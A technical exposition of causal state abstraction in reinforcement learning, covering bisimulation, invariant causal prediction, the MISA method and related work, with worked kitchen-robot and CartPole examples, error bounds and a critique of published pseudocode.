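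Later the sensor comes unplugged and its reading sticks at "clean". The policy that uses it shelves dirty plates and earns 0, while the camera policy still earns 0.89. If the camera had failed instead, the results would be reversed. The two readings are identical in the training data, so no score computed from those data can identify the right one.

A robot that keeps both readings can still fail when a sensor sticks. If it scrubs whenever either reading is "dirty", it copes with a sensor stuck at "clean", but a sensor stuck at "dirty" makes it scrub forever and earn nothing. If it shelves whenever either reading is "clean", it copes with a sensor stuck at "dirty" but not with one stuck at "clean". Both rules are optimal in training.

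Unplugging the sensor in one training kitchen would be enough for state abstraction. Shelving would then earn 1 for some plates with a sensor reading of "clean" and 0 for others, so grouping by the sensor would fail the reward condition. ICP would also need the share of dirty plates to differ between kitchens. Otherwise, the reward for shelving has the same distribution in every kitchen, so the empty set of features passes ICP's invariance test and ICP selects no features.

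### Mirror-image rooms

A robot can be in either of two rooms, each a row of three squares. Each room has a plate rack, at the left end in one and the right end in the other, and the robot earns reward at the rack. The state has two variables, the room and the number of the square, counted from the left. Only the distance to the rack matters, so the six states could form three groups, one for each distance.

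Variable selection cannot form these groups because reward depends on both variables. It must keep both, which leaves all six states separate. It would succeed if the variables included distance to the rack. IRM, which learns its own features, could in principle construct that distance.

Whether bisimulation merges the rooms depends on the names of the actions. It finds the three groups when the actions are "towards the rack" and "away from the rack", but merges nothing when they are "left" and "right", because the definition compares actions of the same name. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) gives an extreme case with γ = 0.9. Two states both have an optimal value of 10K, where K is the size of a reward, but action a is best in one and action b in the other. The bisimulation metric puts them 10K apart, a distance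 equal to the full optimal value of either state.

Lax bisimulation, which Taylor, Precup and Panangaden introduced in 2009, allows an action in one state to match an action with a different name in the other. It assigns Castro's two states a distance of zero and merges the mirrored squares. The robot then needs a rule for translating each group's action back into "left" or "right". The on-policy metric also ignores action names, because it compares only what the current policy does. It merges the rooms only after the policy takes the robot to the rack in both, so it cannot help the robot learn to go there.

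Exact copies are easier to handle than mirror images. Castro describes a grid with a duplicate layer, where each move has a 50% chance of taking the agent to the other layer. Bisimulation merges every cell with its copy. Variable selection works equally well if the layer is a separate variable, but it can't remove the duplication if the state is only a cell number.

### A feature that matters in some states only

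In the four-state kitchen with weak taps, the wallpaper mattered only while the dishes were dirty, but variable selection still had to keep it. Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* that such cases are common. They took standard benchmark models and tried to remove every variable irrelevant to a chosen property, such as the chance of reaching an unsafe state. In 38% of the benchmarks they could remove nothing, because every variable mattered in some state.

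Their alternative looks for causes among the values of variables. It applies to factored MDPs, in which each state is a list of variable values. Their running example is an electric taxi that must deliver a passenger without running out of battery. A 3 × 3 grid already gives 93 states, and a 10 × 10 grid about 8,200. The method has four steps:

1. Solve the MDP for the property, here the lowest achievable probability of running out of battery, and collect the states on one side of a threshold into an "effect set".
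2. Describe every state by yes-or-no statements, such as "battery at least 3".
3. Find the causes. A cause is a combination of statements that guarantees membership of the effect set and stops doing so if any statement is left out. At least one possible state must satisfy it.
4. Group the states that satisfy exactly the same causes.

In the taxi example, "battery at least 1, x at least 2 and y at least 2" picks out every state where the taxi is at the charging station with some charge left. No cause includes the passenger, so the passenger doesn't affect how states are grouped.

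"Cause" here means a sufficient condition inside a model that the user already knows in full, which differs from its meaning in ICP. The method compares no environments and runs no statistical tests, so it offers no protection if the MDP itself changes.

It also loses bisimulation's guarantee, because states in one group can have different transitions. If the abstract model averages over them, its values can be too high or too low. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the true probability of reaching a target is 0.6, but the abstract model gives 0.5 under one grouping and 1 under another. Schmidt and colleagues therefore also build abstract models that give a best and a worst case, for example by letting an opponent choose which state of the group the agent is in. The true value always lies within these bounds.

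Grouping states greatly reduces their number, but the resulting policies vary in quality. On 13 of the 14 benchmarks analysed further, the basic grouping kept less than 20% of the states. A finer grouping, which repeats the procedure on successive slices of the state space, achieved narrow bounds on 10 of the 14 but good policies on only 5.

The method must also solve the full model before simplifying it, and on mid-sized models some searches for causes timed out after 12 hours. Schmidt and colleagues tried to avoid this computation by finding causes in models of about 10,000 states and applying them to versions with up to a million. The larger models again shrank to less than a fifth of their original size, but the resulting policies ranged from nearly optimal to the worst possible.

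### A separate abstraction for each variable

Tomar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, join the two notions by giving every state variable its own abstraction. For variable i, an abstraction φᵢ is model-invariant if

φᵢ(x₁) = φᵢ(x₂) exactly when P(xⁱ | x₁, a) = P(xⁱ | x₂, a) for every action a and every next value xⁱ.

Two states can therefore count as the same for predicting the plate and as different for predicting the soap. The basic definition ignores reward.

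A learner that models each part of the state separately can make predictions for combinations it has never seen. Suppose a robot washes a plate and a pan, and its data include each of them dirty, but never both at once. A bisimulation learner has no data for the state in which both are dirty. But if the plate's next condition depends only on the plate and the action, and likewise for the pan, separate models of the two can predict what happens in that state.

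The causal theorem states that keeping only the parents of a variable's next value gives a model-invariant abstraction. The proof shows only one direction of the definition, that states with the same parent values have the same predictions. The converse can fail, again because some features matter only in some states. In the kitchen with weak taps, the wallpaper is a parent of the dishes' next condition, so this abstraction separates "clean, red" from "clean, blue" even though the dishes stay clean in both.

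Tomar and colleagues find the parents by running ICP once per variable. Each policy that gathers data counts as an environment, since a change of policy is an intervention on the action. This requires several assumptions:

- Given the current state and action, the next values of the variables are independent of one another, so P(x′ | x, a) is the product of the separate probabilities.
- The dynamics are linear.
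- Each variable has only a few parents. If every variable depends on every other, the abstraction is just the original state.
- The data cover everything that any policy could reach. The bound on lost value grows with the worst gap in coverage, and the prediction errors for the separate variables add up.

In one example, three variables each take whole-number values from −10 to 10 and depend only on their own previous value and the action. There are 9,261 states, but predicting a variable requires considering only its own 21 possible previous values and the action. About 1,000 samples from each of three policies were enough for invariant causal prediction (ICP) to find each variable's parents, the earlier variables it depends on. A learner that used those parents quickly estimated the true probability of a test transition, about 0.02, accurately under all three policies. A standard learner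 gave a different estimate for each policy while data were scarce.

This kind of abstraction removes spurious features from individual predictions but not from the robot's input. A television behind the sink no longer affects the prediction for the plate, but it stays in the model because its picture is also a variable to predict, and each frame depends on the previous one. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces *causal bisimulation modelling*, which also learns which variables affect the reward of a given task. It keeps only those variables and the ones that influence them, and it can reuse the learned dynamics for another task.

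For harder tasks, Tomar and colleagues replace ICP with a loss that makes two separately trained models agree about one randomly chosen variable at a time. This version had the higher average return in 9 of 12 comparisons, which covered four simulated robots and three planning horizons. Many of the differences were small relative to the standard errors, but a few were large. With the longest horizon, the simulated cheetah's return rose from 4,305 to 6,602. These results provide little evidence about causal selection because, as Tomar and colleagues acknowledge, the loss does not guarantee that the model uses the right parents.

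### Choosing an approach

State abstraction is the natural choice when the simulator is known. Partition refinement gives an exact answer if the model is small enough. If the model is large and the user cares about a single property, such as safety, the user may be able to shrink the model using causes found in a smaller version, but the resulting policy needs testing in the full simulator. A simulator also makes it easy to repaint the walls or unplug a sensor, which supplies the variation that the constant feature and the duplicate sensors lacked.

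ICP needs data from more than one environment, so it can't be used on a log from a single environment. An encoder that learns to predict reward and its own next output is more realistic, though its abstraction is only as good as the log's coverage of states and actions. Listing the inputs that never change and those that always agree with each other is useful before training, because a person will have to decide how to handle them. Logs from several policies are better than logs from one because they can help identify what each variable depends on, but they don't help with features that no policy can change, such as wallpaper.

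Causal selection suits problems with data from several labelled sites. ICP is practical when the inputs are a short list of measured variables. IRM and its successors can be used on camera images, but their guarantees are much weaker. The variables ICP selects are best treated as a minimum set, so the next step is to train a policy on them alone and compare its return with that of a policy that uses every input. If the return is clearly lower at the training sites, the selection has left out something the task needs. Abstraction can then merge states that differ in ways that don't matter, using only the selected variables. Abstracting first is risky, because an abstraction learned from pooled data may group states by spurious features such as wallpaper. It also makes sense to keep one site out of training to test the selection, since equal returns at the training sites are no evidence that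 it will work elsewhere.

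## Applying invariant causal prediction to reinforcement learning

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) looks for the direct causes of one target, such as the reward for the current step. A robot also needs the features that affect its later rewards, such as the soap level, so Zhang and colleagues run ICP repeatedly, working back from the reward to its causes and then to their causes. They prove that the full set of these variables gives a bisimulation in every environment. Lyle restates the result in the 2022 thesis with more explicit assumptions.

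### A causal graph that repeats over time

The setting is a family of block MDPs, whose environments differ only in their observations. For the theorem, an observation is a list of variables rather than an image. Some of these variables make up the hidden state, and the rest are spurious.

Variables in an MDP often influence each other in a loop. In CartPole, the pole's angle affects its angular velocity, which affects the angle. Unrolling the graph over time removes such loops by giving each variable a separate node for every step. Arrows then run only from the variables and action at step t to the reward at step t and the variables at step t + 1. A target's parents must therefore be among the current variables and the action, so ICP only has to predict the reward, or the next value of one variable, from those.

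Zhang and colleagues add two assumptions:

- Given the current observation, the next values of any two variables are independent. Lyle gives an example that breaks this rule, in which a single coin toss sets two variables at every step. The process is still an MDP, but the variables leave out the coin, which is the common cause.
- The intervention that defines each environment must not be on an ancestor of the reward, a restriction that is hard to square with ICP's need for varied data. The 2020 paper states the restriction in its appendix, and Lyle includes it in the theorem.

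### The theorem and its proof

Let S contain every variable in the reward function, together with all the ancestors of those variables in the unrolled graph. Write [x]_S for the values of these variables in observation x. Theorem 1 of the 2020 paper states that the abstraction

φ_S(x) = [x]_S,

which keeps the variables in S and drops the rest, is a bisimulation in every environment of the family.

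The proof shows that any two observations x and y that agree on S have the same rewards and the same chances of reaching each group.

1. The reward depends only on variables in S, so x and y have the same reward for every action.
2. Any parent of a variable in S is also an ancestor of the reward, so it is in S too. The next values of the variables in S therefore depend only on their current values and the action. Write f([x]_S, a, [x′]_S) for the probability of those next values.
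3. The environments differ only by interventions on variables outside S, so f is the same in all of them.
4. By the independence assumption, the transition probability in environment e splits into two factors:

   Pₑ(x′ | x, a) = f([x]_S, a, [x′]_S) · Pₑ(other variables in x′ | x, a).

5. A group contains all observations with the same values on S. Summing over a group leaves f unchanged, while the other factor adds up to 1. The chance of reaching the group is therefore f([x]_S, a, [x′]_S), which is the same for x and y.

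In the kitchen, f covers the plate and the soap, and the other factor covers the television and the wet patch. The independence assumption simplifies the algebra, but the theorem would still hold without it as long as the noise at each step is drawn independently of earlier steps. This is because summing any joint distribution over the dropped variables gives the distribution of the kept ones.

Because f is the same in every environment, all the environments reduce to the same small MDP, which is more than the 2020 theorem states. Lyle makes this part of the definition, using the stronger condition that rules out keeping a wallpaper colour that was constant in training. The thesis also proves the theorem differently, by showing that the variables in S can serve as the hidden states of a block MDP, with the other variables as noise, so that dropping them is the same as decoding the hidden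 state. An optimal policy for the small MDP therefore carries over to every environment in the family.

### Why the reward's parents are not enough

In CartPole, the reward's parents are the cart's position and the pole's angle. Suppose an episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, and each step lasts 0.02 seconds. An abstraction that keeps only the reward's parents can't distinguish between two states in which the cart is in the centre and the pole leans 5 degrees, even if the pole is at rest in one and falling at 100 degrees per second in the other.

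Both states earn the same reward now. After four steps, the falling pole has moved at least 8 degrees and the episode is over unless the cart has corrected it, while the other pole has barely moved. An abstraction that keeps only position and angle merges these two states, although they have different chances of reaching each of the next groups. In the unrolled graph, a path runs from the angular velocity at step t through the angle at step t + 1 to the reward at step t + 1. A similar path runs from the cart's velocity through its position to the reward, so S contains all four variables.

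### Running the linear algorithm by hand

Zhang and colleagues call their approach MISA, for model-irrelevance state abstraction. The linear version starts with a list of targets that contains only the reward. It takes a target off the list, uses ICP to find the target's parents, and adds them to both the result and the list. It repeats this until the list is empty.

They test it on a system with three variables:

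x₁′ = x₁ + ε₁

x₂′ = x₂ + ε₂

x₃′ = x₂ + ε₃

The reward is a linear function of x₁ and x₂. The third variable is a noisy copy of the previous value of x₂, so it correlates with the reward without affecting it. The three training environments have soft interventions on the noise variables.

Suppose the reward is x₁ + x₂ and every variable starts at 0. Each noise term has variance 1, except that environment A raises the variance of ε₁ to 4, B does the same to ε₂, and C to ε₃. The table gives the error variance, after two steps, of the best linear prediction of the reward from each set of variables.

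| Predictors | A | B | C | Same in all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 10 | 4 | no |
| x₁ | 2 | 8 | 2 | no |
| x₂ | 8 | 2 | 2 | no |
| x₃ | 9.5 | 6.8 | 3.8 | no |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| x₁ and x₃ | 1.5 | 4.8 | 1.8 | no |
| x₂ and x₃ | 8 | 2 | 2 | no |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |

The two sets that pass have x₁ and x₂ in common, so ICP returns those two.

The next targets are x₁′ and x₂′. For x₁′, ICP has to leave out environment A, which disturbs the target. x₁ has the same variance in B and C, so the empty set passes the invariance test and ICP returns no parents. The same happens for x₂′ in A and C. The algorithm still ends with the correct set, x₁ and x₂, because each variable's only parent is its own previous value, which is already in the result.

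### A slip in the printed pseudocode

The pseudocode in the 2020 paper does not quite match this description. It runs ICP on a target only if the target is not yet in the result set, but it adds parents to that set before it takes them off the list. In the three-variable system, it runs ICP on the reward and adds x₁ and x₂ to both the result set and the list. It then takes each variable off the list and skips it because it is already in the result set.

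As written, the algorithm therefore stops at the reward's parents. In CartPole, it would return the position and angle but omit the velocities, which is the mistake the theorem is meant to prevent. The thesis gives the same steps, but both texts describe the algorithm as finding all the reward's ancestors, so the error is probably in the write-up rather than the idea.

The three-variable test could not have exposed the problem, because both of the reward's ancestors are also its parents. A workshop version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues gives different equations, with x₂′ = x₁ + ε₂ and x₃′ = x₃ + ε₃. If the reward in that system depended on x₂ alone, the algorithm, followed literally, would return x₂ and miss x₁, even though the next value of x₂ depends on x₁.

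The fix is to keep a separate record of the targets already expanded and to check that record instead of the result set:

1. Take a target off the list. If it is on the record, skip it.
2. Otherwise, put it on the record and run ICP on it.
3. Add the parents that ICP returns to the result, and put them on the list.

The search still ends, even though many variables are their own ancestors, because it expands each one only once.

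With n variables, each ICP call uses an error rate of α/n. The search can include a wrong variable only if some variable is not an ancestor of the reward. There are then at most n − 1 ancestors, so at most n calls (one for the reward and one for each ancestor) could introduce the first wrong variable. The chance of including any wrong variable is therefore at most α, provided that ICP's assumptions hold in every call.

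A bigger concern is that ICP often omits true parents, and one omission can cause others. If it fails to find that the velocity affects the position, the search may never reach the causes of the velocity. Theorem 1 applies only if the result contains all the ancestors, so the conditions for identifying every parent have to hold at each stage. The method also assumes linear relations and may have to test every subset of variables for every target. With 10 variables, that could mean 11 calls to ICP, each with 1,024 tests.

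### The nonlinear version

A camera image has no ready-made list of variables to test. For this case, Zhang and colleagues train several neural networks together:

- A shared encoder φ produces a latent state that should describe only the task.
- A separate encoder ψₑ for each environment describes everything else.
- A shared dynamics model predicts the next task state from φ(x) and the action, and a separate model for each environment predicts the rest.
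- A decoder turns the two predictions into a predicted next image.
- A reward model predicts the reward from φ(x), the action and φ(x′).
- A classifier C receives φ(x) and predicts which environment the image came from.

The shared parts minimise

J = J_D + α_R J_R − α_C H(C(φ(x))),

where J_D is the squared error of the predicted image and J_R is the squared error of the predicted reward. H is the entropy of the classifier's output, which is highest when the classifier gives every environment the same probability. The constants α_R and α_C set the weights of the reward and entropy terms.

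In each round of training, the agent acts in every environment and stores what happens. The environment-specific parts then learn to reduce J_D, the shared parts learn to reduce J, and the classifier learns to identify the environment. The classifier and the shared encoder are trained against each other, since the encoder's loss is lower when the classifier is uncertain.

For example, the decoder needs the background colour to draw the next image, but it can get the colour from ψₑ. If φ also encoded the colour, the classifier could use it to tell the environments apart, so the entropy term is meant to push the colour out of φ.

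ICP checks whether features have the same relation to a target in every environment, while the classifier checks whether the features themselves have the same distribution. The blue kitchen has only clean plates and the yellow one only dirty plates, so the state of the plate identifies the kitchen as reliably as the wallpaper does, and the entropy term pushes the encoder to discard both. The reward loss pushes it to keep the plate, and the outcome depends partly on the loss weights. A television that shows the same mix of programmes in every kitchen does not help the classifier, so the entropy term does not push the encoder to discard it.

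Lyle points out that a learned policy may visit different states in each environment, especially early in training, even when the environments start with the same mix of states. Lyle also acknowledges that, compared with variable selection, it is harder to guarantee that this encoder will discard environment-specific information in a new environment. The nonlinear method has no counterpart to ICP's 1 − α guarantee, and a low loss does not show that φ contains only causes of the reward.

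### What the error bounds cover

Zhang and colleagues also prove bounds that apply to a learned encoder whether or not it found the right features. For a policy π, the bound on the value error is

|Q^π(x, a) − Q̄^π(φ(x), a)| ≤ (J_R^∞ + γ L J_D^∞) / (1 − γ).

Q^π is the policy's true action value, and Q̄^π is its value in the learned model. J_R^∞ is the largest error in the predicted reward for any observation and action. J_D^∞ is the largest Wasserstein distance between the predicted and actual distributions of the next latent state. L is a constant such that two latent states at distance d differ in value by at most L × d.

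To derive the bound, let Δ be the largest value error. One step contributes a reward error of up to J_R^∞. Predicting the wrong next latent states changes the value by at most L J_D^∞, and the values of the next states may themselves be wrong by Δ. The errors about the next step count only γ times as much, so

Δ ≤ J_R^∞ + γ L J_D^∞ + γΔ,

and solving for Δ gives the bound. With γ = 0.9, L = 1, a reward error of 0.01 and a dynamics error of 0.02, the bound is 0.28. In the first kitchen example, a clean plate and a dirty one differed in value by only 0.11, so even small model errors can leave a bound too loose to be useful.

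Zhang and colleagues argue that the two errors depend on the total number of training samples, not on the number of environments, which would improve on earlier bounds for learning many tasks. This argument seems too optimistic for new environments. J_R^∞ and J_D^∞ are worst-case errors over all observations, including images from kitchens the robot has never seen, and more samples from the old kitchens do not limit the errors on those images.

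Another bound deals with the change of environment directly. Let T be a learned model that predicts the next latent state, with an error of at most δ in the training environment. In Lyle's version, which assumes deterministic dynamics, the expected error in the test environment is at most

δ + 2L · W₁(D_train, D_test).

Here L limits how fast the next latent state can change with the current one, and W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between the latent states visited in the two environments. The proof pairs test states with training states. Moving from one member of a pair to the other changes the model's prediction by at most L times their distance, and changes the true next state by at most the same amount, hence the factor of 2. (This requires the learned model to respect the limit L as well, which the theorem states only for the true dynamics.)

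If φ drops everything specific to the environment and the robot visits the same task states in both environments, W₁ is zero and the test error is at most δ. If the latent states are 0.1 apart on average and L is 1.5, the bound rises by 0.3. The formula shows why an invariant encoder should help, but measuring W₁ requires data from the test environment. Zhang and colleagues also concede that the theorem's requirements are hard to guarantee in practice.

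They also prove that some error is unavoidable when the block condition fails. Suppose the same image shows a dirty plate in one kitchen and a clean plate in another, with true values of 0.89 and 1. If the two cases are equally common, any single estimate has an average error of at least 0.055.

### The experiments of 2020

Zhang and colleagues ran four experiments, one with the linear method and three with the nonlinear one.

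In the linear experiment on the three-variable system, MISA used data from the three training environments to select x₁ and x₂. The researchers fitted one linear predictor to those two variables and another to all three, and tested both in new environments that fixed x₃ at various values. The predictor without x₃ had no test error, while the other's error grew with the value of x₃. This result follows from the algebra if MISA selects the right variables. If a predictor gives x₃ a weight of only 0.01, fixing x₃ at 1,000 shifts the prediction by 10.

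The second experiment used images of Cheetah Run, a DeepMind Control suite task with a simulated two-legged runner. The two training environments had random background colours, and the two test environments had different ones. The models learned to predict the runner's dynamics, not to control it. MISA had a lower test error than a model trained on the pooled data without the invariance term. MISA with a single training environment did worse, apparently because it kept information about the background. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) started with a much higher error that fell very slowly, and the researchers found it very brittle to tune.

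The imitation experiment also used Cheetah Run. The learner was trained to copy an expert policy, which had itself been trained on the cheetah's physical state. The learner saw images from two camera angles and was tested on a third. During training, the test error in predicting the expert's actions rose for every method, a sign of overfitting, but it rose more slowly for MISA. The experiment did not show whether the learned policy could make the cheetah run.

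Only the last experiment involved full reinforcement learning. The task was to swing up and balance the pole in a version of CartPole, using the physical state as input. The researchers added an environment label and a copy of one state variable to the input. They multiplied the copy by 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other, and 3 in the test environment. They added a little noise to the true variable, which made the learner more likely to rely on the noise-free copy.

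A policy that relied on the copy would misjudge the state in the test. If it had learned to divide the copy by 1.5, a compromise between the training factors, its estimate would be twice the true value. Over 10 runs, MISA had a much smaller gap between training and test returns than soft actor-critic (SAC) trained on the pooled data or SAC with an IRM penalty. Plain SAC failed in the test even without the added noise.

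These experiments are small. The nonlinear ones each used two training environments, and the test environments changed the same feature that varied in training. They show that the idea could work with very few environments when the training data vary the right feature. They are less informative about a robot camera with hundreds of changing features, and they predate the larger models and training sets of 2026. IRM's poor results are weak evidence against invariance in general because IRM is sensitive to tuning.

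### Invariant policies when some causes are hidden

In a block MDP, the observation contains everything needed to identify the hidden state. Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Policy Learning*, study contextual bandits in which this does not hold. In a contextual bandit, an agent observes some variables, takes a single action and receives a reward. In their medical example, the action is a drug dose, the observed variables describe the patient, the hidden variables are genetic factors, and the environment is roughly the continent where doctors collected the data.

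Their main example has a hidden variable U and two observed ones, X₁ and X₂. The link between U and X₁ depends on the environment:

X₁ = γₑU + noise.

Action 0 adds U to the reward and action 1 subtracts it. X₂ also affects the reward in the same way in every environment. Suppose γₑ is 1 in training and −1 in the test, and U and the noise both have variance 1. When X₁ = 2, the best estimate of U is 1 in training and −1 in the test. Apart from the effect of X₂, action 0 is therefore better than action 1 by 2 on average in training and worse by 2 in the test. A policy that uses only X₂ avoids this reversal.

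Saengkyongam and colleagues call a set of observed variables invariant if, under a policy that uses only that set, the reward has the same distribution given those variables in every environment. They judge a policy by its average reward in its worst environment. They prove that the best policy that uses only an invariant set does at least as well, in every environment, as any policy that always takes the same action. Under stronger assumptions, they prove that no policy does better in its worst environment. One such assumption is that every environment has a counterpart that looks the same but in which the unstable variables carry no information about the hidden ones.

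The guarantee requires the policy to ignore X₁, even in an environment like the training one, where X₁ is useful. If the environments are known to differ only slightly, a policy that uses X₁ may do better in all of them.

Saengkyongam and colleagues also prove that invariance is unnecessary when there are no relevant hidden variables, because ordinary policy optimisation on the pooled data then already gives the best worst-case performance. This result assumes that all combinations of the observed variables can occur in every environment. When that assumption fails, MISA may still help in a block MDP, where the observation identifies the state. The test environments for MISA fixed x₃ at new values or tripled a variable that training had only doubled, and the blue training kitchen never contained a dirty plate. A feature can therefore be worth dropping because its relation to a hidden cause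 may change or because the training data may not cover its new values.

Testing for invariance is harder when the data include actions than in ordinary prediction, because the data come from an old policy that may have used the unstable variables. If that policy chose its actions partly from X₁, the environment affects the reward through X₁ and the action. The set containing only X₂ can then fail the test even though it is invariant for a policy that uses X₂ alone.

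The solution is to resample the data, weighting each observation by the probability of its action under a new policy that uses only the candidate variables, divided by the probability of that action under the old policy. The resampled data approximate data from the new policy, and the test checks whether the prediction errors have the same mean in each environment. Testing one such policy is enough for each set of candidate variables. The old policy must have given every action a nonzero probability, because reweighting cannot supply data on actions that were never taken.

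In simulations based on the same example, Saengkyongam and colleagues trained policies on 10,000 observations from two or six environments. In unseen environments, the shortfall from the best possible reward stayed bounded for the policy that used only X₂, but could grow large for the policy that used both variables when the environment was far from the training ones. They then tested all four subsets of the variables 500 times at each of several sample sizes, from 1,000 to 81,000. The test usually accepted the set with only X₂, and it rejected the other sets more often as the sample size grew. With the total amount of data fixed, the test was more powerful when the data came from more environments. The simulated system satisfied the theory's main assumptions, so these results check the method under favourable conditions.

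### Later versions and tests

Choosing good actions does not require full invariance. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* (2023) requires only that the differences between the actions' expected rewards stay the same across environments. Suppose two treatments give average rewards of 5 and 3 in one hospital, and 9 and 7 in another where patients are healthier. The rewards change, so full invariance fails, but the first treatment is better by 2 in both hospitals. The paper splits the expected reward into a part that depends on the treatment and is the same in every environment, and a part that can vary between environments but does not depend on the treatment.

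This work also began with one-step decisions, which have no later rewards for a feature to affect. Velocity in CartPole matters through its effect on later rewards. Successors for longer tasks include causal bisimulation modelling and the method of Tomar and colleagues, which uses a separate abstraction for each variable.

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a more recent survey, calls a representation causally invariant if the reward, given the representation and the action, has the same distribution in every environment. This condition alone does not guarantee a good policy. In CartPole, the position and angle satisfy it without the velocities, which a good policy also needs. The survey's text mentions the ancestors of both rewards and transitions, but its formula covers only the immediate reward.

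da Costa Cunha and colleagues also add spurious features to three versions of CartPole with different physics. They report that their algorithm, CausalPPO, reduces the performance gap by 99.8–100%. CausalPPO ignores the spurious features by construction, so the result shows how much an agent can gain once those features are gone. It is not evidence that an algorithm can find them from the data, which is the problem that MISA set out to solve.

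## What has to be observed for the causal method to work

Unlike CausalPPO, MISA has to find the spurious features from data, which it can do only if the data meet several conditions. Most of these concern the sensors and record-keeping, but the most awkward one concerns which variables differ between the training environments.

### Separate variables and one-step effects

The linear version of MISA selects a subset of the inputs, so each input must itself be a causal variable. Suppose two sensors measure mixtures of the dirt on the plate, s, and the lighting in the room, ξ, giving readings of s + ξ and s − ξ. The reward depends on s, which is half the sum of the readings, so a correct selection has to keep both readings, and the lighting stays in the input. As with the randomly mixed inputs on which the metric methods failed, selection can help only after the learner has learned better variables,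 in this case ones that separate the dirt from the lighting.

Inputs can also overlap. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot arm that reports both its joint angles and its hand position. The angles determine the position at the same instant, so either may predict a target as well as the other. If ICP accepts one set with only the angles and another with only the position, it returns neither.

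MISA also assumes that every effect takes one time step, and that the next values of any two variables are independent given the current observation. The coin toss in Lyle's thesis violates the second assumption because it sets two variables at once. Suppose the toss decides whether a plate is dirty and whether a lamp is on, and the reward depends only on the plate. Theorem 1 still holds, in that dropping the lamp gives a bisimulation. But the lamp predicts the reward exactly as well as the plate does, so the data can't show which of them to drop, and ICP again returns neither. A training environment in which someone switches the lamp by hand would show which one the reward depends on.

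Slow recording causes a similar problem, even when effects in the underlying process always come after their causes. If the camera saves one frame every ten seconds, the scrubbing, the clean plate and the wet patch may all appear in the same frame. The candidate causes then include consequences, which can no longer be excluded by the order of events.

### Observations that reveal the hidden state

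The block condition requires each observation to come from only one hidden state. Zhang and colleagues give a lower bound on the average error in estimated values when this fails:

average error ≥ δ · (H(V | X) − 1) / log₂|V|.

V is the true value of the hidden state under a fixed policy, |V| is the number of different values V can take, and δ is the smallest gap between any two of them. H(V | X) is the uncertainty about V, in bits, that remains after seeing the observation X. The bound uses Fano's inequality, which limits how often a guess from incomplete information can be correct.

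The bound proves that ambiguity can cause error, but it underestimates how much. If eight equally common states, with values 0, 0.1 and so on up to 0.7, all produce the same image, the remaining uncertainty is 3 bits and the bound is 0.1 × 2/3, or about 0.07. The best possible estimate has an average error of 0.2. With only two values, the uncertainty is at most 1 bit and the formula never gives more than 0, even though confusing a clean plate with a dirty one had an unavoidable error of 0.055.

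Hidden variables also affect what ICP selects. Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data*, restate a result for this case. Under suitable assumptions, including that effects do not cancel exactly, every variable ICP would return with unlimited data is an ancestor of the target, though not necessarily a parent. This weaker guarantee is enough for MISA, which is meant to find ancestors, but ICP misses more of them when some variables are hidden.

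A selection method can only choose among the variables it is given. If CartPole's sensors reported the cart's position and the pole's angle but neither velocity, no subset of the inputs would be enough to tell whether the pole was about to fall. Adding the previous readings to the input would largely fix this, because the learner could estimate the velocities from the change between readings.

### Environment labels

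MISA tags each stored step with its environment. If someone merges the logs of ten kitchens without the tags, ICP has only one environment, so it returns nothing.

Random errors in the environment tags make ICP miss causes, but they don't make it more likely to include false ones. In the earlier worked example, the variance of Y was 2 in environment A and 5 in environment B. If a random quarter of the tags in each of two equally large samples are wrong, the apparent variances become 2.75 and 4.25. The smaller difference is harder to detect, but Y still relates to its parents in the same way under both tags. Peters and colleagues show that ICP's guarantee holds for mixtures like these.

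Pfister and colleagues' method needs no environment tags if the data come in sequence. It looks for predictors whose relation to the target stays the same throughout, and it can use changes in the other variables even when their timing and causes are unknown. This suits a robot's log covering many months in which people repainted walls and replaced lamps without recording the dates. Guessing the environments by clustering the data and then running ordinary ICP is riskier, because it can invalidate ICP's guarantee or reduce its power. The sequential method assumes linear relations with Gaussian noise, and it returns no predictors if nothing changed during the recording.

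### Where the interventions may fall

ICP learns from differences between environments, so it matters which variables differ. Peters and colleagues guarantee that ICP finds every parent of the target under conditions that involve interventions on every variable except the target. MISA applies ICP to the reward and then to each ancestor of the reward, so the ancestors have to vary to meet these conditions.

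A block MDP family rules out most of that variation. If the soap dispenser in one kitchen is jammed, the soap level there follows different rules, and the kitchens no longer share the same hidden dynamics. Lasting interventions are allowed only on variables that do not influence the reward. Lyle notes that interventions on the starting state, such as sending dirtier plates to one kitchen, are still allowed. But each episode then supplies only one transition in which the variable has the chosen value. Changing the policy also leaves the dynamics unchanged, and it can vary whatever the robot controls. Tomar and colleagues obtained their environments this way.

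The earlier worked example shows what the restriction costs. It had one cause and one consequence of Y:

Y = X₁ + ε_Y

X₂ = Y + ε₂

This time, X₁ and ε_Y each have variance 1 in both environments. Only the variance of ε₂ changes, from 1 in environment A to 4 in environment B.

| Predictors | Best prediction of Y in A | Best prediction of Y in B | Error variance in A | Error variance in B | Same in both? |
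|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| X₁ | X₁ | X₁ | 1 | 1 | yes |
| X₂ | 2/3 X₂ | 1/3 X₂ | 2/3 | 4/3 | no |
| X₁ and X₂ | 1/2 X₁ + 1/2 X₂ | 4/5 X₁ + 1/5 X₂ | 1/2 | 4/5 | no |

The empty set and {X₁} both pass, and they have no variable in common, so ICP returns nothing, however much data it has. The variation shows that X₂ is unreliable but provides no evidence that X₁ matters. Peters and colleagues make the general point that intervening on a target's consequences can only rule those variables out as parents.

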